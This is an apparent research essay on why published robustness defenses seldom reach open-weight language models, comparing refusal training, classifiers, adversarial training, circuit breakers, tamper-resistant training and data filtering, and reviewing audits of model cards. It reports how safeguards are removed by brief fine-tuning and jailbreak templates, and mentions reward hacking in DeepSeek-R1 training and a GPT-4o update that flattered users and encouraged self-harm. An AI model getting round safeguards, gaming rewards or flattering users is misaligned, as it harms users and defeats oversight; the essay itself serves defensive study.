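# Why academic robustness defenses rarely reach deployed open-weight models

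## The path from a published defense to a deployed model

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that determine its output. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI have released language models this way. Major developers usually train these models to decline dangerous requests before releasing them. Researchers, many of them at universities, have published many robustness defenses, which are methods meant to keep a model's safeguards working when someone tries to defeat them. Little of that work is visible in the models people download. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the release documents of the ten most downloaded model families of 2025 and found no mention of tamper-resistant training, which aims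 to stop users from removing a model's safeguards by altering its weights.

### What changes once the weights are public

A company that keeps its weights private controls access to the model. It can screen prompts and answers with a safety classifier (a separate model that can block them), watch for misuse, close accounts, and patch the model after launch. Publishing the weights removes most of these protections.

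Anyone running an open-weight model on their own machine can leave out safeguards that sit outside the model, such as classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), still considers these safeguards useful because they prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated misusers, and give companies that build on the model a starting point. But these benefits depend on users cooperating or lacking the skill to remove the safeguards.

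Users can also change the model itself, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. According to the Institute, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current fine-tuning defenses, including ones designed to resist tampering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that even ordinary, harmless datasets can erode a model's safety training, so the damage need not be deliberate. Casper and colleagues grant that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard, so a practical defense can only make the job harder. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim that a model "resists tampering" means little unless it specifies how much tampering.

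Finally, developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, learned from outside evaluators that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Deleting the original files does not help much once others have copied them. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, a site that distributes model files, whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. It also counted 8,164 compressed repackagings of such models. All were published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The repackaged copies are stored in other people's accounts and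 on other sites, so they remain available after the version they came from is removed.

Irreversibility also makes it harder to deploy defenses developed after a model's release. A developer who finds a better defense a month later can publish an improved checkpoint (one released set of a model's weights) but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, cannot guarantee that users will adopt it. A defense that isn't ready by the release date therefore mostly has to wait for the next model.

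### Who decides at each step

A defense begins as a paper. Its authors choose the problem, the models to test on and the attacks to test against, and reviewers decide whether the result deserves publication. The authors then decide whether to release working code. Neither publication nor code release requires the method to run on a large commercial model.

A developer planning a training run then decides whether to use the defense, and that decision depends partly on the type of defense. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues, methods that retrain the model are among the most common defenses. They add almost nothing to the cost of answering a request, but even when the code is public, each model needs its own round of training, with its own computing costs, data and expertise. Training-data filtering, which removes hazardous material so that the model never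 learns it, has to happen before the longest and most expensive phase of training. Casper and colleagues note that a filtering mistake may only show at the end of that phase, and fixing it could mean starting over.

The developer also decides whether to release the weights, when, and with what attached. No common standard governs these decisions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Z.AI, a Chinese developer whose staff co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, released its GLM-5.3 model first to vetted security partners, then more broadly through its own service, and as downloadable weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), describes a different test for its Inkling models. The company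 fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, compared them with open-weight models already in circulation, and released the models because the fine-tuned versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattack tasks. This is a sensible way to estimate added risk, but it gives a developer below the frontier little reason to harden its model's refusals, since the model passes the test without them.

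Many people use open-weight models through a hosting provider instead of downloading them. The provider runs the models on its own machines and sells access. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, the provider is often the developer itself. A host regains much of the control that the developer gave up, because it can screen every request with a classifier that customers cannot remove. The host decides whether to do this and which checkpoint to serve, and it pays the costs.

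Finally, many people modify the model after its release. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16%, and quantized models (compressed to run on smaller machines) for 4%. Most of the people who modify models presumably have no interest in removing safeguards. But a good share of what people run is no longer the checkpoint the developer tested, and the developer's controls, as Tse and colleagues put it, "do not travel with the weights".

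### Five stages of adoption

An "adopted" defense can be anything from code in a repository to a protection that millions of people use without knowing it. This section divides adoption into five stages and follows an invented defense through them. Suppose a university group devises Holdfast, a training method that makes a model keep refusing harmful requests after someone fine-tunes it.

| Adoption stage | What has to be true | How Holdfast would get there |
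|---|---|---|
| Paper | Researchers have published the method with results | The group reports that two small models kept their refusals |
| Public code | Outsiders can run the method | The group posts its training scripts |
| Companion tool | Someone offers the defense as an optional part alongside a model | The group publishes an add-on file that users of a popular model can load or ignore |
| Released weights of a widely used model | A developer has built the defense into a checkpoint that many people download | The popular model's developer trains its next checkpoint with Holdfast |
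| Default setting at hosts | Customers get the defense without asking for it | Hosting providers serve that checkpoint as standard |

Not every defense goes through every stage. A safety classifier never enters the main model's weights, so it goes straight from companion tool to host default, and the host then has to run a second model on its traffic. Holdfast is trained into the weights, so the hard step is getting a developer to train with it. After that, a host adopts the defense just by serving the checkpoint unchanged. A demonstration on a small research model that few people use leaves Holdfast at the second stage, however good the results are. The stages measure only adoption, and even after Holdfast reaches the last one, someone can still remove it by fine-tuning the model.

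### Resisting jailbreaks, resisting tampering, and not knowing

Much confusion about robustness comes from treating three aims as one.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Xu and colleagues study resistance to jailbreaks when the weights stay as the developer left them, and they explicitly exclude attackers who can fine-tune the model. That assumption is fair for a closed model. For an open-weight model, it leaves out the easier attack, which is altering the weights, so a defense could do very well on their benchmark without slowing down anyone willing to do that.

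Resisting tampering means the safeguards survive alterations to the model. This was Holdfast's aim, and the one aim missing from the release documents Casper and colleagues read.

The remaining aim is a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge altogether, so that removing its refusals reveals nothing. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering the training data could be more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defenses added after training. However, Casper and colleagues describe a filtered model that could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a text containing the answer. Some methods for suppressing knowledge after training prevented this but failed under tampering. Thinking Machines regards filtering as an open research question, partly because a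 model that reasons well might work out what its developer withheld.

### How researchers keep score

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful output sought. In the formal version that Xu and colleagues use, the attacker takes a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse, transforms it into a jailbreak prompt, and receives a response R. A judge, usually an automated one, decides whether R fulfils the intent of P. Over a set of attempts,

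attack success rate = (attempts where Judge(R, P) = true) ÷ (all attempts).

The judge compares the response with the original request because the jailbreak prompt may look nothing like it.

The attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks the tester picks, how strict the judge is, and how many tries count as one attempt. If a single try works 5% of the time and tries are independent, an attacker with twenty tries succeeds about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Xu and colleagues also object to relying on this one number, because an attack with a high rate may not work consistently from run to run, and two attacks with the same rate may exploit different weaknesses.

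The choice of attacker probably matters most. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and adjusts the attack to it, as a real adversary would. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defenses this way and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of old prompts is therefore weak evidence that a defense works.

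A defense can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing every request. That rate therefore needs to be read alongside the over-refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the model declines or blocks, such as a nurse's question about dangerous drug doses. A defense that halves successful attacks may still be a bad trade for a developer if it turns away many legitimate users, and the developer can't judge this if the paper omits the over-refusal rate.

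### Why defenses might stall

Casper and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why release documents don't mention these techniques: developers do not use them widely, developers use them without documenting it, or effective techniques do not exist yet. The first leaves open why developers don't use them, and adding possible reasons brings the list to five. The explanations overlap, since a weak defense makes any drawback harder to justify, but they lead to different predictions.

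Perhaps the defenses do not work. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes technical risk mitigations for open-weight models as "immature", and the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest the same about jailbreak defenses. If the defenses do not work, independent testers should break most of those they try, and developers lose little by ignoring the literature.

Academic defenses may work but be too burdensome to deploy. Xu and colleagues find that they add computation, either up front for retraining or at every request for extra passes through the model or calls to a second one. Lost capability and over-refusal are also drawbacks. If these drawbacks are the obstacle, we would expect developers to favour less demanding defenses even where stronger ones exist.

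Maintaining a defense is a separate burden, because new attacks keep appearing and a method tuned to one model has to be redone for its successor. One would therefore expect abandoned code, and defenses that appear in one release and are dropped from the next.

A defense may also go unused because nobody is rewarded for adopting it. Casper and colleagues write that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models, and that researchers face high risk for limited reward. Of the five possible reasons, this is the only one that would keep a cheap, effective and well-maintained defense from being used.

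The last possibility is that developers have adopted more defenses than they document. Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" does not imply "not implemented". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers use adversarial training (training a model against attacks to help it resist similar ones) on nearly all state-of-the-art models, and major developers are now adopting techniques to make open-weight models tamper-resistant. The second claim is hard to interpret because the passage groups tamper-resistant training with data filtering and jailbreak defenses, which serve different aims. If undocumented adoption is common, released models should hold up better under testing than their documentation suggests.

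## How the main defenses work

These explanations may not fit every defense equally well, because some defenses are far easier to adopt than others. Much of the difference comes from the stage at which a defense is applied. A language model first goes through pretraining, a long phase in which it learns to predict text from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training is much shorter and turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Serving is the stage when the finished model answers users' requests. A developer can teach refusals during post-training with little extra work, whereas data filtering has to happen before pretraining.

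### Refusal training

Refusal training usually starts with supervised examples. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a suitable refusal, and adjust the model's weights to make those refusals more likely. They use the same procedure, with different examples, to teach a model to summarise a document or fix a program.

Preference optimization works with pairs of answers. For each prompt, a person or another model marks one of two answers as better. For an ordinary question that is the more helpful answer, and for a harmful request it is the refusal. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict these judgments and then trains the main model to produce answers that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the reward model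 and train on the pairs directly. For one pair, made up of a refusal r and a compliant answer c, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(r) / p₀(r) ) − log( p(c) / p₀(c) ) ] )

Here p(r) and p(c) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the refusal and to the compliant answer. The probabilities marked p₀ come from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from the end of the supervised stage. The ratio p(r) / p₀(r) shows how much more likely the refusal has become since preference training began, and p(c) / p₀(c) does the same for compliance. The difference between the logarithms of these ratios is the margin by which training has favoured the refusal. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so we can read the result as the probability that the refusal is the preferred answer, and −log turns a high probability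 into a small loss.

At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5, and training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the compliant answer. The bracket is now about 1.39. Multiplying it by β gives about 0.69, σ(0.69) is about two thirds, and the loss falls to 0.41.

The remaining term, β, controls how far the model drifts from the reference. When β is large, a small shift in the probabilities is enough to make the loss low, so the model stays close to where it began. The method also gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could ruin the model's output.

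Refusal training fits easily into existing practice, largely because the formula for direct preference optimization is not specific to safety. A developer who already runs preference optimization to make answers more helpful can add refusal pairs to the same dataset. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler to implement and more stable than the reinforcement learning it replaces. Developers who prefer reinforcement learning can use it to teach refusals too, and OpenAI taught refusals to its gpt-oss models during post-training, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

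Refusal training changes only how likely the model is to give each answer. It makes a compliant answer improbable but doesn't remove the knowledge behind it, and someone with the weights can use the same kind of training to make the model comply again. To adopt refusal training, a developer needs example pairs and a post-training run that it was going to do anyway. Serving the model costs no more than before.

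### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier does not change the main model. An input check scores the user's prompt before the model answers. An output check scores the answer once it is complete or while the model is still producing it. If a check finds a problem, the system sends a stock refusal instead.

The classifier produces a score s, its estimate of the probability that the text is harmful, and the system blocks the text when s is at or above a threshold τ. As *OpenGuardrails* (2025) explains, lowering τ catches more borderline harm but produces more false alarms. No value of τ prevents both missed harm and false alarms unless the classifier separates harmful from harmless text perfectly.

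Because most requests are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can block many legitimate ones. If a host receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block 900 harmful requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. This is presumably why operators often begin by choosing the share of traffic they are willing to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for classifiers built at Anthropic so that the system refused 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations.

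Many users of open classifiers keep the conventional threshold of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) varied the threshold for two such models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, and found the best F1 at around 0.1. F1 falls both when a classifier misses harm and when it raises false alarms. The best setting also depends on what counts as harm. Qwen3Guard, an open classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, labels text safe, unsafe or controversial. Its strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and its loose mode treats it as safe. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the largest version scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on a set of prompts called Aegis, but 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on another set, ToxicChat. A host that already runs this classifier can switch modes by changing a setting, but it has to know which mode suits its customers.

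Classifier designs have become more elaborate as attackers have found ways around them. A coded answer can look harmless without its prompt, so Cunningham and colleagues gave their classifier both together. They also used two stages, in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger, more accurate one. Because the first stage forwards suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them, it can be oversensitive without annoying users.

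Safety guardrails can run on modest hardware. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small classifier that labels text in a single pass performed about as well as a far larger one that writes out its reasoning first. The paper notes that current benchmarks may be too easy to reveal the benefit of reasoning.

An even lighter option is a probe, which scores the main model's own activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers and turns it into a probability of harm. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little calculation. But the activations are hard to access, because popular serving programs such as vLLM process many users' requests in one batch, reshuffle the batch at every step, and expose only the model's final scores for the next token. *Undercurrent*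 (Khatri, 2026) presents an extension that matches activations to requests, but it relies on undocumented parts of vLLM, so it supports only one minor version of the program. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach that uses modified versions of vLLM and SGLang, another serving program. Ant Group also had to adapt its probe separately to each of the 29 open models it covers.

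Downloaders can leave out any classifier or probe, because the main model's weights run just as well without it. OpenAI accordingly warned businesses using gpt-oss that some of them would need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's services.

Anyone adopting an ordinary classifier must therefore control the service, have enough computing power to run a second model, and choose a threshold carefully, but does not need access to the main model's training. A probe uses less computing power but requires changes to the serving program.

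### Adversarial training

Refusal training uses a fixed set of examples, and attackers look for prompts unlike any of them. Adversarial training brings that search into the training process. *MixAT* (2025) gives the standard objective, which in simplified notation is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in N(x) of L(x′, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a harmful request, y for the desired response, and L for the loss, which is high when the model responds badly. N(x) is the set of disguised versions of x that the attack may use. The inner max searches that set for the version x′ that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer min then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x′. Training alternates between these two steps, so each new search runs against a slightly more robust model.

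For language models, L usually has three parts. The first lowers the probability of a harmful answer to the disguised request. The second raises the probability of a safe answer. The third keeps the model good at ordinary tasks. Without it, the model could do well on L by refusing every request.

The inner search accounts for most of the extra computing. If each search takes ten steps, every update to the weights takes roughly eleven rounds of calculation instead of one. Searching over text takes even more, because words are discrete and a program has to test substitutions instead of making a word slightly more harmful. According to *MixAT*, one method that trained on text attacks, R2D2, needed more than 100 GPU-hours for a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026)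 still treats the computing needed for text attacks as a problem to solve.

To make adversarial training more efficient, researchers have attacked the model's internal values instead of its input text. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that an attack can adjust by arbitrarily small amounts. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) reports that searching for attacks on these embeddings is orders of magnitude more efficient than searching over text. Latent adversarial training attacks the activations in the model's deeper layers in the same way.

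Most of these altered embeddings don't correspond to any words, so the model trains against attacks that no user could type. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why this could still help. In its simplified model, allowing larger changes to the embeddings during training improves a theoretical bound on robustness to attacks made of ordinary tokens. In practice, the protection carries over only partly. *MixAT* found that models trained with altered embeddings or deeper activations remained vulnerable to a range of text attacks. It proposed combining the two kinds of attack in training by rephrasing the harmful request in words, then altering the embeddings of the rephrased version.

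Anyone with a model's weights can do adversarial training without access to the original pretraining run. They need a set of harmful requests with good and bad answers, code for the attack, and extra computing power. The result is an ordinary checkpoint that a host can serve with the software it already uses.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breaker training disrupts the internal states associated with harmful answers, without searching for attacks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that attackers can disguise a request in endless ways, but a model must still pass through those states to write a harmful answer. Disrupting them should therefore make the wording of the request matter less.

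The method uses two sets of text. One contains harmful material, and the other contains ordinary conversations that the model should continue to handle normally. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy through low-rank adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. At each step t out of T, training reduces

L = c₁ × max(0, cos(h, h₀)) + c₂ × ‖k − k₀‖

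In the first term, h and h₀ are the activations of the new and the original model on harmful text. Their cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Reducing it pushes the new model's activations away from the ones that supported the harmful answer, and the max stops the push once they reach a right angle. In the second term, k and k₀ are the two models' activations on ordinary text, and the distance between them should stay small. The weight c₁ starts at its full value and c₂ starts at zero, and the two are equal by the end of training, so the method first disrupts the harmful activations and gradually puts more weight on preserving normal behaviour.

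The method is harder to apply to models that already refuse harmful requests, because a refusal keeps them from entering the states that the method needs to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore trained on harmful answers with the requests removed. They also added examples of proper refusals to the ordinary set so that the model would keep refusing. A model with circuit breakers normally refuses, and if an attacker gets past the refusal, its answer tends to break down into nonsense.

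To use this method, a developer needs the model's weights, the two datasets, and training code that can access the model's activations. It should take considerably less compute than adversarial training on text because it skips the attack search and trains only the adapters. It does not change how the model is served.

### Tamper-resistant training

Neither adversarial training on prompts nor circuit breakers prepare a model for someone who changes its weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned models protected by each method and found that both then gave in to most jailbreak attempts. Their own method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), keeps the min-max idea but makes fine-tuning the attack. Holdfast, the invented defense in the previous section, would belong to this family. TAR's objective is

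min over θ of λ₁ × average over attacks of R(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × K(θ)

The expression attack(θ) stands for the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned them. R is high when the safeguard no longer works on those altered weights. K is high when the unaltered model has lost ordinary ability, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. Strictly speaking, TAR averages over a set of simulated attacks instead of finding the single worst one. The procedure runs as follows:

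1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or a method that scrambles its activations on hazardous subjects.
2. The training program simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps.
3. At intervals along the way, it measures R, that is, how badly the safeguard has failed.
4. It returns to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would achieve less, while also keeping K low.
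5. It repeats the cycle with other simulated attacks.

In step 4, TAR approximates the attack as a fixed shift and applies the correction directly to the starting weights, because it may not be feasible to calculate exactly how changing those weights would affect the result of 64 steps of fine-tuning.

The choice of R was crucial. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to keep its predictions on hazardous text close to random guesses throughout the attack. This worked better than maximising the attacker's training loss, which taught the model to obstruct the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. For refusals, they used the preference loss described above, calculated after the simulated attack, so that the model would still favour refusing after someone had tampered with it.

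Simulating attacks takes a lot of compute. The experiments on hazardous knowledge ran 750 cycles of 64 steps, or 48,000 steps of simulated attack, for a model with eight billion parameters. The work used eight NVIDIA A100 processors, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that scaling to larger models is computationally challenging. They also assume the attacker has limited resources, since anyone able to spend a large fraction of the original pretraining cost could train an unprotected model instead.

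TAR also has a less visible drawback for honest users. If someone fine-tunes a TAR model on data that happens to include some of the restricted subject, the resulting model may perform badly in general. That could deter the use of TAR in open-weight models, which people download partly to fine-tune. It is also unclear how far the protection extends beyond the attacks used in training. Casper and colleagues point out that TAR and similar methods each train against a narrow class of tampering, and suggest that a more varied set might produce broader resistance.

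To adopt TAR, a developer needs the model's weights, data on the hazardous subject, simulated attackers, and far more computing power than for ordinary refusal training. The developer doesn't need to repeat pretraining, and a host can serve the finished model normally.

### Training-data filtering

Filtering acts before pretraining, whereas the defenses that retrain a finished model all try to control knowledge it already has. The developer scores every document in the pretraining collection for hazardous content and discards those that score above a threshold. The model is then trained on the remaining documents with the usual objective of predicting the next token.

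Setting the filter's threshold involves the same tradeoff as setting a classifier's, except that the mistakes remove harmless documents instead of blocking users' harmless requests. A strict filter for biological weapons will also remove some harmless biology. Casper and colleagues describe a multi-stage filter that took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model but discarded many harmless documents. Computing is therefore a small part of the work, because the developer also has to decide what to remove, in many languages.

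Filtering training data works better against some harms than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing material on an entire scientific field can produce a durable safeguard, but filtering for simple tendencies such as toxic language does not. Hacking is harder to filter because attacking a system and defending it require much of the same knowledge. Results also depend on the details of the filter. OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the gpt-oss training data, but a later test cited by Casper and colleagues found the filtering ineffective.

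When filtering works, an attacker has to teach the model the missing material, which may not be difficult. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody yet knows how hard it would be for an attacker to find suitable data.

Filtering is the only one of these defenses that requires control of pretraining. Pretraining gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, which gives an idea of how much compute it would take to start over with a different filter. A company that builds on someone else's open-weight model can't filter the pretraining data because pretraining is already finished.

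### Requirements compared

The last column covers whether a defense survives a download, meaning whether it arrives with the weights and whether it withstands later changes to them.

| Family | Point in the pipeline | What the adopter needs | Does it survive a download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Post-training | Example answers or preference pairs; little beyond the usual training | Arrives with the weights, but brief fine-tuning can remove it |
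| Safety classifier | Serving | A second model, computing power to run it, and a threshold setting | No; the downloader can leave it out |
| Activation probe | Serving | A probe trained for the particular model and modified serving software | No; the downloader can leave it out |
| Adversarial training on prompts or activations | Post-training | The weights, attack code, and extra computing for the inner search | Arrives with the weights, but does not prepare the model for fine-tuning |
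| Circuit breakers | Post-training | The weights, two datasets, and access to activations during training | Arrives with the weights, but does not prepare the model for fine-tuning |
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR) | Post-training | The weights, simulated attackers, and much more computing | Arrives with the weights and aims to withstand a limited amount of fine-tuning |
| Training-data filtering | Before pretraining | Control of the pretraining data and run | Yes, where the filter works, until someone supplies the missing knowledge |

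## What release documents say was adopted

If developers chose the defenses that require the least from them, refusal training and classifiers should be common and tamper-resistant training rare. The obvious place to check is the material developers publish with a model, usually a technical report and a model card (a shorter description on the model's download page). Developers are describing their own products, so these documents are good evidence of what they wanted people to know and weaker evidence of what they did.

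### The audit of ten model families

The audit by Casper and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, is the most direct attempt to check these documents for defenses. Using Hugging Face download statistics as of 15 October 2025, the researchers took the ten organizations with the most all-time downloads among those that had released a general-purpose language model that year. They then selected each organization's most downloaded model, treating a family of sizes that shared one report as a single entry. The selected models were Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite-3.3, Phi-4, EXAONE-Deep, LLaDA-8B and GLM-4.5. The list does not include Llama, Mistral, Kimi or OLMo.

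Casper and colleagues then looked for five kinds of safeguard in each model family's documents and graded what they found by length alone: no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper. A vague paragraph therefore outranks a precise sentence. They describe the result as a record of disclosures and warn against using it as a scorecard.

Release documents for six of the ten model families mention safety-related data curation. Those for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 cover it in a few sentences; those for gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4 in a paragraph; and those for Granite-3.3 in a section. Only the gpt-oss documents report tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. None of the families' documents mention tamper-resistant training, staged release (gradually widening access before publishing the weights) or provenance methods, such as watermarks that help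 trace a model's copies. Of the six image and video models in the audit, two have documents that mention safety-related data curation, and none has documents that mention any of the other measures.

Six is an upper limit on how many of these families report filtering their pretraining data for safety. Casper and colleagues note that some of the passages they counted describe safety fine-tuning late in training, which changes how a model behaves but doesn't keep hazardous material out of its pretraining data.

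Casper and colleagues' review of earlier work on tamper-resistant training includes circuit breakers and latent adversarial training alongside TAR. The audit's count of zero for tamper-resistant training therefore applies to most of the academic training methods described in the previous section. The audit did not look for adversarial training on prompts.

The audit also left out ordinary refusal training and safety classifiers, because it covered only safeguards with distinct implications for open-weight models. Developers of closed models use both, and anyone with the weights can switch a classifier off. A developer with a row of "no mention" may therefore still have used these or other safety measures that the audit didn't cover.

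### How much to read into a zero

A developer may have implemented a defense that its release documents don't mention. It might keep quiet about the defense to avoid helping attackers, or because the staff who wrote the report wanted to highlight other work.

Still, silence is stronger evidence that a defense wasn't used for some defenses than for others. Tamper-resistant training takes a lot of computing, and a developer that had used it would have an achievement to advertise. Suppose three of the ten developers had used it. If each had a 50% chance of mentioning it, the chance that none mentioned it would be one in eight. If each had a 70% chance, it would be below 3%. These probabilities are invented, but they suggest that widespread secret use is unlikely, while one or two unreported cases would be no surprise. Silence is much weaker evidence about a routine step, such as adding a few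 thousand refusals to a fine-tuning dataset, which a developer may not think worth mentioning.

### Five hundred model cards

Ten families is a small sample. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. Only 106 cards referred to an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model.

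Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords in twelve risk categories drawn from guidance by NIST, the US standards agency. A card counted towards a category if it contained at least one of its keywords. Information security had the most cards, with 288, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with 256, and harmful bias with 183.

The keyword counts are better read as a loose upper bound on how many model cards discuss these risks. They put discussion of weapons of mass destruction in the cards of half of the most popular open-weight models, which is implausibly high. The weapons category includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities counts. The information security category also includes "capabilities", as well as "availability". These are the two most common categories, and both match a word that is ordinary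 in model descriptions. The counts also don't show which defenses the developers used.

The comparison between developers is more reliable, since the same loose keywords apply to everyone. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, and Qwen's contained few. Longer cards tend to contain more keywords, so part of the difference between developers may be house style. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts, and DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss models appeared among both the sparsely and the extensively documented ones. Popularity apparently does little to make a developer write more about safety, and Chae and colleagues conclude that user demand does not drive this documentation.

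The 500 cards are therefore not 500 independent observations. Qwen models alone made up 19.2% of the sample, so a change to one company's template could shift the totals noticeably. The cards can also omit a company's practices. For example, Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the models' cards nor their licences refer to it.

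The safety information that model cards do contain is often too general to act on. Chae and colleagues found many warnings along the lines of "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested the model or when its safeguards failed. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, July 2025), a smaller study that had similar findings, compared 26 sets of guidelines on ethical AI with ten model cards. Sixteen of the sets call for an explanation of security measures against outside threats, which none of the ten cards provides. Seventeen call for an explanation of measures to increase robustness and reduce harm, which one card provides. The sample is tiny and includes a speech recognition model and a text-embedding model, which have no refusals to protect. But five of the ten cards came from a pool that earlier studies had praised, so the researchers were not seeking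 out bad ones.

### DeepSeek's reports

Counts like these measure how much developers write, so learning what they did requires reading a report in full. DeepSeek is a useful case because its R1 model received "no mention" in all five of the audit's columns.

DeepSeek has published a fairly detailed account of R1's safety training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, collected 106,000 prompts with answers, labelled the answers safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and used them to train a safety reward model that scores one answer at a time. A second reward model, trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, scored helpfulness. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, each general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and the matching reward model supplied the score. For safety prompts, the score covered R1's written reasoning as well as its final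 answer.

This makes R1 an example of refusal training by reinforcement learning, but only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that final stage used these reward models. Guo and colleagues had found that longer training against a preference reward risked reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without getting better at the task. With the helpfulness reward model, they found that scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

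R1 had poor resistance to jailbreaks. The DeepSeek team wrote 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English, then combined questions from this set with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o judged the answers. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the plain questions and 85.9% of the jailbroken ones. For DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model built on the same base, the figures were 17.6% and 36.4%.

Counting adopted defenses would miss the gap between the two models. Guo and colleagues built R1's reward models on V3's pipeline and used similar preference pairs and prompts. Both models would be counted as having refusal training, yet R1 gave in to jailbreaks more than twice as often as V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), by outside researchers, also reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, and raises the question of whether training for reasoning is the cause.

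That study also describes R1 as a model that "has not undergone extensive safety training", which seems inconsistent with the 106,000 labelled prompts. Both can be true if "extensive" refers to the training's effect or to its 400 steps. Timing may also partly explain the discrepancy. R1 came out in January 2025, but DeepSeek's safety report uses benchmark results recorded in April, the month the outside study appeared, so anyone judging the model by its launch documents could not have seen those results. An audit's result can therefore depend on which version of a report the auditors read.

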